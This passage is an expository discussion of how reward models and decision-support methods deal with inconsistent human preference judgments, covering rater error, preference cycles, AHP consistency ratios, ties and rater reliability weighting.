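Selection may also fail because the pairs that most divide the plausible reward models are often the hardest for people to judge. Suppose the models split evenly over which answer is better in one pair and 90 to 10 in another. If raters make errors 5% of the time on both, a judgment of the evenly split pair provides 0.71 bits of information about which models are right, and a judgment of the lopsided pair provides 0.30 bits. But if the error rate on the evenly split pair rises to 19%, both pairs provide about 0.30 bits. At 30%, the evenly split pair provides only 0.12 bits, less than the lopsided pair.

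Error rates of about 20% are realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated their judgments agreed with themselves 68% of the time. If their preferences stayed the same and each answer was independently wrong with the same probability, that probability was 20%, because 1 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.68. The 68% is an average over all the repeated pairs, so the error rate was probably higher for the closest pairs.

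Choice experiments in market research provide more direct evidence. Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, found that people answered less consistently when the questions were statistically more efficient. The options in an efficient question typically differ on most criteria, which provides information about many weights but gives people more to compare. Designers who assume the same error rate for every question will therefore overestimate how much they gain from efficient ones.

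Some selection rules choose close pairs even though they assume that people make more mistakes on them. In an example adapted from Zhao and Jun, a program has to find the winner in each of 15 unrelated pairs, 14 with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. If the program divides its questions almost equally among the pairs, the number of answers it needs is roughly proportional to 15/0.1², or 1,500. Zhao and Jun's rule stops asking about a pair once its winner is clear, so the number of answers it needs is roughly proportional to 15 + 1/0.1², or 115.

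Most of those 115 answers concern the close pair, for which the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better option only a 52% chance of winning. The calculation works if the answers are independent. But a rater who overlooks a factual error will probably overlook it again, and other raters may overlook it too. Asking a hundred times would then only increase the probability the program assigns to the wrong option being better.

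Close pairs can mislead a program even without such shared errors. Zhao and Jun simulated 100 pairs, 60 with a clear winner and 40 that were close. The two options in each close pair differed in nearly the same way. A rule that always selected the pairs that seemed closest concentrated on these 40 and yielded little information about the others. It did much worse than every other rule, including random choice.

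The difficulty of close pairs probably doesn't fully explain the failure with the crowd workers. In Zhou and Biyik's simulations, the teacher made most of its errors on close pairs, yet selection still helped three of the five methods. Zhao and Jun's rule also favors close pairs, and it beat random choice on answers from real raters. If difficulty did cause the failure, the pairs must have been hard for more reasons than closeness. For instance, a selection rule may favor unusual pairs because the plausible models were trained on few like them, and raters may find unusual behavior hard to judge because they have seen little of it too.

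Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, argue that hard choices reveal more than easy ones. They consider an observer who watches a doctor decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor treats everyone whose probability of a heart attack is at or above some threshold. If the doctor treats a patient with a 12% probability but not one with 8%, the observer knows that the threshold is between 8% and 12%. A threshold of 10% means that the doctor considers missing a heart attack nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If every test result were conclusive, any sensible doctor would make the same decisions, and the observer would learn nothing about this trade-off.

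The number of decisions the observer needs is proportional to 1/(pε), where ε is the desired precision and p measures how common patients near the threshold are. If such patients are ten times rarer, the observer needs ten times as many decisions. Laidlaw and Russell show that the observer can sometimes recover the doctor's preferences even if the doctor ignores some of the available information, as long as the doctor does so consistently.

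The argument is sound, but the uncertainty in it is about the facts of the case. The doctor doesn't know whether the patient is having a heart attack, yet applies the threshold without error, even to a patient just above it. The theory doesn't cover a doctor who hesitates near the threshold and sometimes decides differently about identical patients. Laidlaw and Russell also studied decisions that people make anyway, and they warn that people may find it hard to evaluate options in the abstract when a program asks them to.

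The argument supports asking raters questions in which two criteria conflict. If one answer is both more accurate and clearer than the other, nearly everyone will choose it, and the developer learns nothing about how raters weigh accuracy against clarity. Comparing a very accurate but confusing answer with a clear one that contains a serious mistake would reveal much more, and a rater with a firm view could still choose easily.

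A rater who can't choose between two options can still provide useful information by saying so. Corrente and Greco (2017), in *Efficient Pairwise Preference Elicitation Allowing for Indifference*, extended robust ordinal regression so that raters can declare two options equal if the difference in value is below a personal threshold. In the earlier example, the weight w was somewhere between 0.44 and 1, and the program presented the options (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.72), whose values differ by 0.72w − 0.52. A forced choice halves the range. If the rater instead says the options are equal, and their threshold is 0.05, then w must be between 0.65 and 0.79, which is a quarter of the range, and the rater didn't have to guess. This calculation requires a value for each rater's threshold, which will vary in a large pool.

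## What makes an answer inconsistent

A buyer who can declare two homes equal will contradict themselves less often, but some contradictions will remain. These have at least five possible causes, which a program can't tell apart from the conflicting answers alone. If the program asked the same questions again, the results would differ depending on the cause.

| What happened | Example | Answer if the program asks again |
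|---|---|---|
| A slip | The buyer clicks on the wrong home | Usually the home they meant |
| A cycle | The buyer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and means it | The same three answers |
| A changed mind | After a walk in the rain, the buyer prefers the flat to the house | The new answer |
| A missing preference | The buyer has no view but has to pick one | Either home, almost at random |
| A preference outside the assumed formula | The buyer prefers C to B and B to D, which no weighted sum allows | The same two answers |

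The first four can produce answers that conflict with any fixed ranking, but the last produces answers that conflict only with the assumed form of the value function. The ranking C, B, D is valid, and curves with a single bend were enough to reproduce it.

A reward model treats all five causes of inconsistency as random noise. If raters split evenly on a pair of answers, both get the same score, whether the raters had no preference, misread the texts or held strong and opposite views. The equal scores may still predict the next rater's choice well, but a developer can't tell from them whether people consider the answers equally good.

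### The consistency ratio

The analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from pairwise comparisons, has its own measure of inconsistency. The decision maker states how many times as important one item is as another, from 1 for equal importance to 9 for extreme. Saaty (1987), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls these judgments consistent if they multiply correctly:

a(i,k) = a(i,j) · a(j,k)

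A buyer might say that price is twice as important as size and size is twice as important as location, but then call price and location equally important. These answers are inconsistent because the first two imply that price is four times as important as location.

| | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Size | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Location | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The computer calculates the largest eigenvalue of this table, which is the largest number λ for which some list of weights w satisfies A·w = λ·w. For n items, λ equals n if the judgments are consistent and exceeds n if they aren't. With three items there is a shortcut:

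1. Divide the direct judgment by the one that consistency requires, and take the cube root: t = ∛(1/4) ≈ 0.63.
2. The eigenvalue is λ = 1 + t + 1/t ≈ 3.22.
3. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1) = 0.22/2 ≈ 0.11.
4. Dividing this by the average index for random judgments, which is about 0.58 for three items, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.19.

The usual limit is 0.1, so the analyst would ask the buyer to reconsider. The method still produces weights, here 0.41 for price, 0.33 for size and 0.26 for location. Price gets about 1.6 times the weight of location, a compromise between the buyer's direct comparison of the two and the ratio implied by the buyer's other two answers.

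The consistency ratio measures how far a person's judgments are from multiplying consistently, and doesn't show whether the person has a ranking. Someone who says that A is three times as important as B, B three times as important as C, and A three times as important as C has ranked the items, but their ratio is 0.12, above the limit of 0.10. Saaty allows finer judgments such as 1.2 when items are close. Someone who rates A at 1.2 times B, B at 1.2 times C and C at 1.2 times A has given a cycle that no ranking fits, but their ratio is only 0.03. The scale can also force inconsistency. If A is five times as important as B, and B five times as important as C, then A should be 25 times as important as C, but the scale stops at 9. Answering 9 gives a ratio of 0.10, right at the limit, although the person has made no mistake.

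*On the Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparisons* (Mazurek and Perzina, 2017) reports an experiment in which people familiar with the method compared between three and seven objects. Only 3% of their tables were fully consistent, and 36% exceeded the inconsistency limit of 0.1. The number of objects made no difference. Many of the people whose tables exceeded the limit may still have had a clear ranking.

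The answer scale also affects measured inconsistency. In *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues had 120 students compare universities, 30 on each of four scales. They converted the results to a common measure, from 0.5 for perfect consistency to almost 1. Students who stated ratios or degrees of preference averaged between 0.69 and 0.78, and those who stated differences averaged between 0.96 and 0.99. The researchers advise against asking for differences, but the conversion may account for much of the gap. Suppose someone says that A beats B by 10 points, B beats C by 10 and A beats C by 15. The last answer is 5 points below the consistent value of 20, which converts to 0.99. The same opinions expressed as 1, 1 and 1.5 convert to 0.62.

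Saaty's rule also applies to reward models, in a slightly different form. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of one answer beating another must multiply in the same way. If raters prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by two to one, they should prefer A to C by four to one. If they split evenly on A and C instead, the odds are again 2, 2 and 1. With equally many judgments on each pair, the best-fitting scores predict that raters will choose A over B 56% of the time, B over C 56% and A over C 61%, but the actual rates were 67%, 67% and 50%. A single rater's choices have no such odds, so only a reversal or a cycle can show that they conflict.

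### Reversals among washing machines and homes

Korhonen and colleagues looked for conflicts of this kind in their 1990 experiment with washing machines and homes. All 72 students began from the same option in each problem. In every round, they named desired levels and picked the best option on the screen, and they could continue for as long as they liked. They received extra course credit, and the researchers promised them more information about the home they chose.

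The researchers counted a cycle whenever a student preferred A to B after earlier preferring B to A. This definition is looser than the three-way cycle in the table above. For instance, one student picked machine 7 from a list that also contained machine 32. In the next round the student saw both again and picked machine 32, which was $78 cheaper and used slightly less electricity but took 11 minutes longer.

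In the washing machine problem, 32% of students reversed a preference at least once, and in the homes problem 18% did. These rates are high given that the students made only about two rounds of choices on average, and so had few opportunities to contradict themselves. Six students reversed preferences in both problems, compared with about four expected if reversals in the two problems were unrelated, so there is little sign that some people are especially prone to them. Two of the researchers, who initially suspected that the students hadn't taken the task seriously, also reversed their preferences when they tried the program.

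In 33 of the 36 cases, the student passed over an option when it first appeared and chose it later. The student may have slipped, changed their mind or had no real preference between the options. The researchers never told the students about their reversals or asked which answer they stood by, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Many students in the experiment also settled on a washing machine that no weighted sum could put first, so their preferences did not fit the assumed formula. A program that relied on a weighted sum would have found conflicts even in the answers of students who never reversed a preference.

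In a later experiment with only two criteria, Korhonen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2012), in *Can a linear value function explain choices?*, found that few people's choices fitted a weighted sum completely. Most people's choices did fit after the researchers removed a suitable 10% of the answers. The weighted sum also predicted choices quite well, even for people whose answers seemed to require a curved function. This suggests many of the conflicts were scattered errors. But removing the answers that fit worst will make almost any formula look better, so the predictions are the stronger evidence.

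### How sincere answers can form a cycle

Korhonen and colleagues explain the reversals of 1990 with two theories from psychology. In Amos Tversky's additive difference model, a person compares two options one criterion at a time and adds up the advantages and disadvantages. In Daniel Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain (loss aversion). In an interactive search, the reference point could be the option the person currently holds.

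The researchers illustrate this with four options:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Criterion 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |

On criterion 1, a difference counts at face value. On criterion 2, its square root counts. Losses on either criterion count 1.075 times as much as gains, which is very mild loss aversion. A person who starts at A then goes round in a circle:

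- **From A to B**, they gain 1.1 on criterion 1 and lose 1.0 on criterion 2. The move is worth 1.1 − 1.075·√1.0 ≈ 0.03.
- **From B to C**, they lose 0.5 on criterion 1 and gain 0.5 on criterion 2. The move is worth √0.5 − 1.075·0.5 ≈ 0.17.
- **From C to A**, they lose 0.6 on criterion 1 and gain 0.5 on criterion 2. The move is worth √0.5 − 1.075·0.6 ≈ 0.06.

Each move looks like an improvement to the person, who makes no errors. Option D can end the search, because no move away from it is worthwhile. But the person would move to D only from A, where the move is worth 0.27, so they will turn D down if the program shows it only when they are at B or C.

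This cycle comes from the square root, not from loss aversion. The person gives up one point on criterion 2 in a single step, which counts as 1 before the adjustment for losses, and regains it in two steps of half a point, which together count as 1.41. All three moves are still worthwhile if gains and losses count equally, and the person no longer moves from A to B if losses count more than 1.1 times as much as gains.

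Stronger loss aversion keeps people at their starting option. In the example, someone who weighs losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains stays at whichever option they start from. A program that tries two starting points might record that this person prefers A to B and also B to A. The person has followed the same rule both times, but their preferences depend on the reference point, so no single value function can describe them. Korhonen and colleagues think loss aversion also helps explain why the students stopped so soon.

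They tested a simple version of the theory on the 45 students who had made enough choices in the homes problem. The choices of 19 students fitted a weighted sum, those of another 20 fitted once the model allowed losses to count more than gains, and those of six fitted neither. This is weak support, because the model had ten adjustable weights, two for each criterion, and each student had made only a few choices. The test also compared options only with the one the student currently held, not with others on the same list. The student who first chose machine 7 over machine 32 did so from a list, so the test would have missed the reversal.

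A rater who sees two answers side by side doesn't hold either of them, so loss aversion probably plays a smaller role. But raters may well compare answers one criterion at a time. Imagine a rater who goes by accuracy if it differs by at least three points, and otherwise by clarity:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 |
| Y | 7 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 7 |

This rater prefers Y to X and Z to Y because each is clearer than the other answer, but prefers X to Z because X is much more accurate. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also attributes cycles in human feedback to different attributes deciding different comparisons. A standard reward model can't represent these cycles because it gives each answer a single score, and scores always have an order. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that this limitation also applies to many elaborate models that still rely on a single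 score. Given only this rater's choices, a standard reward model would score X, Y and Z equally and predict a 50% chance of either answer being preferred in each pair, although the rater never hesitated.

### Ties, exploration and rankings that vary

Korhonen and colleagues considered two simpler explanations for the reversals, one of which is indifference. The students had to pick a machine from every list, and someone who considers two machines equally good may pick a different one each time. Someone who chooses between each pair of three machines by tossing a coin will produce a cycle one time in four, on average. One student chose machine 7, switched to machine 8 for two rounds and then returned to machine 7. Machine 8 cost $11 more, was nine minutes faster and used slightly more electricity, so the student could easily have been indifferent. The researchers accept that this explanation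 deserves further study, but point to earlier experiments in which such violations were predictable and persistent.

The other explanation is that the students were exploring. Picking an option committed them to nothing, so they may have picked some just to see what the program would show next. The researchers doubt this because the students made only about two rounds on average. But that average includes students who stopped after one round and had no chance to reverse a preference. The researchers print the searches of three students who did reverse one, and two of those searches lasted four rounds. They didn't compare the number of rounds between students who reversed a preference and those who didn't, so exploration remains a plausible explanation.

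Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, raise a more general doubt about claims that people have cyclic preferences. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers an adviser a choice of two meeting places. In 20 out of 30 choices for each pair, the adviser picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center. She always picks the closer place, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking changes with the day. Her choices look cyclic when the days are combined, even though each day's ranking has no cycle.

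If a person always has some ranking, even one that varies, their choices must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

because whenever they rank A above B and B above C, they also rank A above C. For the adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just allowed. Another adviser might choose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The majority choices look perfectly orderly, but the sum is 1.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce these choices.

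Regenwetter and colleagues used this condition to reanalyze Tversky's 1969 experiment. Tversky had selected eight of 18 volunteers who seemed prone to cycles, and had them choose between pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five, 20 times for each pair. Six of the eight violated the condition, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using three sets of gambles. Only one student clearly violated the condition, in two of the three sets.

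Simply counting cycles would have been misleading. One student's answers to a set of gambles contained 49 cycles of three but fully satisfied the condition, while the student who violated it had only 29 in one set.

These results show that most of the data can be explained without cyclic preferences, but they don't prove that people have none. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but answers wrongly a third of the time, would produce exactly the adviser's numbers. The test can detect a cycle only if the person makes fewer errors than that. It also needs many answers to the same question, which the 1990 experiment didn't collect. The reversals in that experiment are good evidence that people's answers conflict, but much weaker evidence that their preferences are cyclic.

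The same calculation applies to a pool of raters who each have their own ranking, and it can also apply to AI judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model may use different rankings on different occasions, so its combined choices look incoherent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of comparisons for training reward models, reports that cycles typically occur among similar prompts and answers. Near ties are most likely in such cases, so at least some of these cycles may come from indifference.

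### Answers without a settled preference

People may also answer inconsistently because they had no preference to report. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. In some experiments, people chose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they had rejected.

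How people construct preferences is less clear. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* describes one theory, that people judge an amount of money by its rank among the amounts they happen to remember. A price of €280,000 would then seem high to someone who had spent the morning looking at cheap flats. Other researchers have questioned the methods behind the evidence for this theory.

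Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to reward learning in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that developers should find out whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. A constructed preference still contains some information, while a non-attitude contains none. For example, a rater who picks one answer in 75% of situations has a weak preference for it.

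The researchers looked for both in PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same chatbot to the same prompt. They sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | Example of one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 25 |
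| Constructed preference | 87 and 54 for a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact, such as misreading the answer or the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | 1 |

The examples show that people can score the same text very differently. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores conflicted. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these conflicts, not 57% of all ratings. Each case is a pair of scores, so the three scores for the greeting can count as three cases.

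A broader count in the paper covers 683 pairs of similar exchanges that the same person had scored. In 136 of these pairs, the scores were at least 15 points apart. But in more than half of those 136, the chatbot's answers weren't identical, so the person may have had good reason to score them differently.

The categories depend heavily on the judgment of Ghafouri and colleagues, who classified all 18 conflicts about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes and took this pattern as support for their categories. But they had already assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about such exchanges, so the pattern mostly follows from that assumption. The matching also ignored earlier parts of the conversation, even though a polite reply to a thank-you might deserve a lower score if the advice before it was bad. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify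 borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same.

In their other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system are. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar requests. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

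However, the whole group also rated the first version as more harmful, averaging 80 against 65. The first version mentioned ignoring alarms, while the second mentioned maximizing power, so people may have seen a real difference. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. In an additional survey, 15 people rated two pairs of reworded requests, and only one pair showed a clear effect of wording. The survey had too few people and requests to be conclusive.

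### What the 18.6% figure measures

In the paper, leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. This figure doesn't come from repeated questions, so it isn't evidence that almost a fifth of the labels depended on people who contradict themselves.

Ghafouri and colleagues used three language models to sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme, they then calculated

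inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores

When a rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated requests, the ratio of the two variations is close to 1. This may indicate that the rater's preferences are weak or missing.

Two raters might score the same five requests about self-harm, which range from fairly mild to very dangerous. One scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and grades the requests in every other theme the same way. The other gives all five at least 90 and harmless requests close to 0. The ratio is about 1 for the first rater and close to 0 for the second. But the first rater may just distinguish more carefully between degrees of harm, and might give the same scores again a week later.

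Raters with low ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive. The correlation could also arise because a rater who gives nearly every request in a harmful theme a high score will automatically have both a low ratio and a high average.

The changes in the verdicts are also hard to interpret. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on each request. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the half with lower ratios changed the verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only from the half with higher ratios changed it for 11. The paper doesn't explain how these numbers relate to the 18.6%. It also doesn't report how many verdicts would change if the researchers left out a random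 half of the raters, which could easily change the verdict when the vote is close.

The inconsistency ratio was only weakly related to raters' age, education, politics or other recorded characteristics, so developers could not use these to screen out raters with high ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters, or giving their answers less weight, would produce a better reward model.

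## What to do with inconsistent answers and disagreeing raters

Leaving out an inconsistent rater discards that person's sound answers along with the doubtful ones. Decision support researchers looked for ways to work with conflicting answers, and developers of reward models can use some of them.

### Dropping as few answers as possible

Suppose a buyer prefers home A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking fits all three answers, but if the buyer drops any one of them, a ranking can fit the other two.

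| Dropped answer | Ranking that remains |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Each repair drops one answer and puts a different home first, so dropping as few answers as possible doesn't settle which home is best. The algorithms in *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model* (Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues, 2003) only list the possible repairs and leave the choice to the decision maker.

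The list is more useful when the repairs differ in size. Suppose a program assumes a weighted sum, and three answers imply that the weight on size is above 0.6, below 0.5 and below 0.55. The buyer can drop the first answer, or the second and third together, but dropping only the second isn't enough. One of the algorithms finds such sets as follows:

1. It gives each answer a switch, 0 for keep and 1 for drop, and finds the smallest number of drops that leaves at least one possible set of weights.
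2. It forbids that combination of drops, and any larger one that contains it, and searches again.
3. It stops when no further combination works, or when the combinations exceed a size that the analyst has chosen.

If the conflict appeared only with the latest answer, dropping that answer always resolves it, and the program searches the older answers for alternatives. In the researchers' example with eight constraints, the person could drop the newest answer, either of two pairs of older answers, or a set of four. The researchers list the larger sets because someone may prefer to give up two unimportant answers rather than one important one.

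A person can also weaken an answer without withdrawing it. *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models* (Mousseau, Dias and Figueira, 2006) covers the case where people sort options into classes. Someone who put a home in the top class might accept "top or second" instead. People can also state how confident they are in each judgment, and the program then lists first the ways to restore consistency that change only the least certain judgments. In the paper's example of 11 judgments, changing only the least certain ones was not enough, so the person would have had to weaken a judgment they were fairly sure of.

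The person's reaction to the list also helps identify the cause. They can change an answer if they admit it was a mistake, but if they stand by all their answers, the analyst should change the model. No weighted sum allows the preferences of the buyer who ranked home C above B and B above D, yet that buyer would have been right to refuse every repair.

In a pool of raters, this method keeps the majority's preference. If six raters prefer one answer and four prefer the other, it drops the four because they are the smaller set.

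### Correcting answers automatically

A program can also change answers to make them consistent. In the earlier example from the analytic hierarchy process, a buyer said that price was twice as important as size, size was twice as important as location, and price and location were equally important. Several corrections would make these ratios multiply correctly.

| Correction | Weight on price | Weight on size | Weight on location |
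|---|---|---|---|
| Raise price over location from 1 to 4 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Lower price over size from 2 to 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Lower size over location from 2 to 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Change all three by the same factor, about 1.6 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The last correction produces the same weights the method had already calculated from the conflicting answers, so it makes the table consistent without affecting the decision. The other corrections affect the decision a great deal, and the buyer's answers give no reason to prefer one correction over another.

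Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, tested whether people benefit from such corrections. Eighteen graduate students compared five compact cars, both overall and by appearance. A program then removed the cycles from their answers and calculated a new ranking. Most students said the new ranking didn't represent their preferences any better, and Linares concluded that removing cycles may not be worth the effort. An experiment with 18 people could easily miss a small benefit, but the results of a larger one that also included a problem with known correct answers were hardly more encouraging.

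### Asking the person again

Ishizaka and Antoniades recruited 62 people for the experiment described in *Are inconsistent decision better?*. Each participant compared five ways of traveling to Gatwick airport by preference and five cities by their distance from Portsmouth, which is a matter of fact. If someone's consistency ratio was above the usual limit of 0.1, the program showed them the judgment that fitted worst with the rest and invited them to change it, then went on to the next worst. Participants could refuse every change, according to *Experimental evaluation of the appropriateness of an interactive inconsistency correction* (Antoniades and Ishizaka, 2014).

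The program also corrected the original answers automatically. Participants then saw all three rankings and picked the one that represented them best, without knowing how the program had produced each one.

| | Original answers | Answers the person revised | Automatic correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' choice, travel | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Participants' choice, distances | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Closest to the true distances | 18 | 6 | 7 |

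Everyone who went through the revisions became more consistent but showed little sign of gaining anything else. For travel, the choices split as evenly as if people had picked at random. For distances, the automatic correction was clearly worst, with average errors for the five cities adding up to 0.35, compared with 0.23 for both the original and the revised answers. The original answers were closest to the truth more often than the revised ones, but usually by very little. Ishizaka and Antoniades question whether re-asking is worth the effort.

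This result is less surprising given how the program chose its questions. It always pointed to the judgment least consistent with the others, so anyone who revised that judgment to fit them became more consistent, whether or not it had been mistaken.

Asking again may still help people work out what they want, the benefit Mousseau and his coauthors emphasize. Cavallo and colleagues mention an experiment in which people ranked options directly and then worked through a formal method. Afterwards, 80% changed their first ranking, mostly toward the one the method had calculated. They may have learned something about their own preferences or deferred to the computer.

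Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, propose preventing conflicts instead. Their program checks each judgment as the person enters it and doesn't allow strong contradictions. So far they have tested it in simulations. But a slip in the first answer could block correct answers later, and the analyst would never see the conflict that might have revealed the slip.

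### Letting people say "equal" or "can't tell"

Some conflicts arise only because raters are forced to choose. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) let 33 computer science students say that neither of two chatbot answers was better, and the students did so in 20% of their judgments. The two students judging each pair gave the same verdict on 59% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 19%. On the remaining 22%, only one of them had a preference. If the undecided students had been forced to guess, they would have contradicted the other student on about half of that 22%.

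Developers can include a tie in training by counting it as half a vote for each answer. The penalty is then the average of the penalties for preferring one answer and preferring the other. This average is 0.69 if the reward model scores the answers equally and 1.13 if their scores differ by 2, so training on a tie moves the two scores closer together.

"Can't tell" should not have this effect, because the rater has not said whether the answers are equally good. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) counts "no preference" as half a vote each way but excludes "can't tell" from the data.

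A person may also understand both options well and find them incomparable. An analyst can distinguish this from a tie by improving one option slightly. A buyer who considers two homes equal should prefer the first once its price falls by €1,000. If the buyer still can't decide, they probably didn't consider the homes equal. Raters who judge one pair after another rarely get this follow-up question.

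A tie option also lets hurried raters answer without comparing the two items carefully. A developer who offers it would have to watch for raters who choose it far more often than others do on the same pairs.

### Keeping every answer and modeling the errors

Most reward models keep all the answers and rely on the Bradley–Terry formula to absorb the conflicts. The formula assumes that everyone is equally prone to error. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that gives each rater a reliability, β:

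P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

If A's reward is one point higher than B's, a rater with a β of 3 chooses A 95% of the time, one with a β of 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with a β of 0.2 chooses it only 55% of the time. If a developer knows that one of two answers is better by one point but not which, a single judgment from the first rater is as strong evidence as 15 unanimous judgments from raters like the third. Weighting raters by β, unlike removing the unreliable ones, still uses whatever information their answers contain.

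β is hard to estimate because the true rewards are unknown. The computer estimates it from how well a rater's choices fit scores calculated from everyone's choices. Suppose nine raters like bullet points and a tenth, who is just as careful, dislikes them. On pairs that differ mainly in bullet points, the tenth rater will keep contradicting the fitted scores and will look unreliable. The developer could distinguish this rater from a careless one by repeating some questions, because only the careless rater's answers would change.

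A single β per person is also crude, since a programmer may judge code very well and legal advice poorly. Liu and colleagues describe versions in which reliability depends on the type of prompt or on the rater's background. These versions either need more answers from each rater or must assume that people with similar backgrounds are similarly reliable.

### Training raters to answer as the model assumes

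Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change people's answers to fit the model. Participants watched pairs of short clips in which a vehicle moved around a grid. The vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal.

The researchers considered two rules that people might use to compare clips. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. In the first clip, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In the second, it makes three moves straight toward the goal.

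- **Points within the clip:** the first clip earns −1 and the second −3, so the first is better.
- **Quality of the decisions:** after the first clip, the vehicle is 13 moves from the goal and can finish with 36 points at most. After the second, it is seven moves away and can finish with 40. The second clip is better.

Most algorithms that learn from such clips assume people follow the first rule, partial return. Untrained people's answers fitted the second rule, regret, more closely. The researchers then tried several ways of moving people toward one rule or the other.

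| Intervention | People per group | Moved toward points within the clip? | Moved toward quality of decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number for each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

The first intervention isn't practical, since a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward. The last one replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random jumps, another wording moved people significantly toward an unintended rule.

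They suspect that learning to calculate the quality of decisions and then learning a new game tired people out. Participants who had learned the calculation reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned the simpler rule.

One objection is that training changes what the answers measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that it changes only how people turn what they want into a choice. They could check this in their experiment by comparing the learned reward with the true one, because they had taught everyone the point values. Training usually improved the learned reward. But when people had learned to count points within the clip and then judged the same game, the algorithm learned a worse reward, even though their answers fitted its assumption better. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the point-counting rule, which can leave the true reward undetermined.

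So a better fit between the reward model and the raters' judgments doesn't prove that the developer has learned more about what people want. Nobody has a list of true point values for a chatbot's answers to check the model against. If developers train raters until the reward model predicts them well, they can't easily tell whether the model has improved or the raters have learned to imitate it.

The two rules also hardly differ when a rater judges a single answer, as in most language model training. The difference matters more for agents that act over many steps. Raters may adapt their answers even without training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who believed they were teaching a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it norms they considered desirable.

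### Pooling several people's answers

If three members of a family are choosing a home together, an analyst can estimate a value function for each of them. The value functions can show that two members prefer the flat and one prefers the house, that they disagree about the garden, and perhaps that all three could accept the cottage next door. Mousseau and colleagues mention a lack of consensus as one reason why answers conflict. If the analyst records who gave each answer, their list of repairs also shows which members would have to give way.

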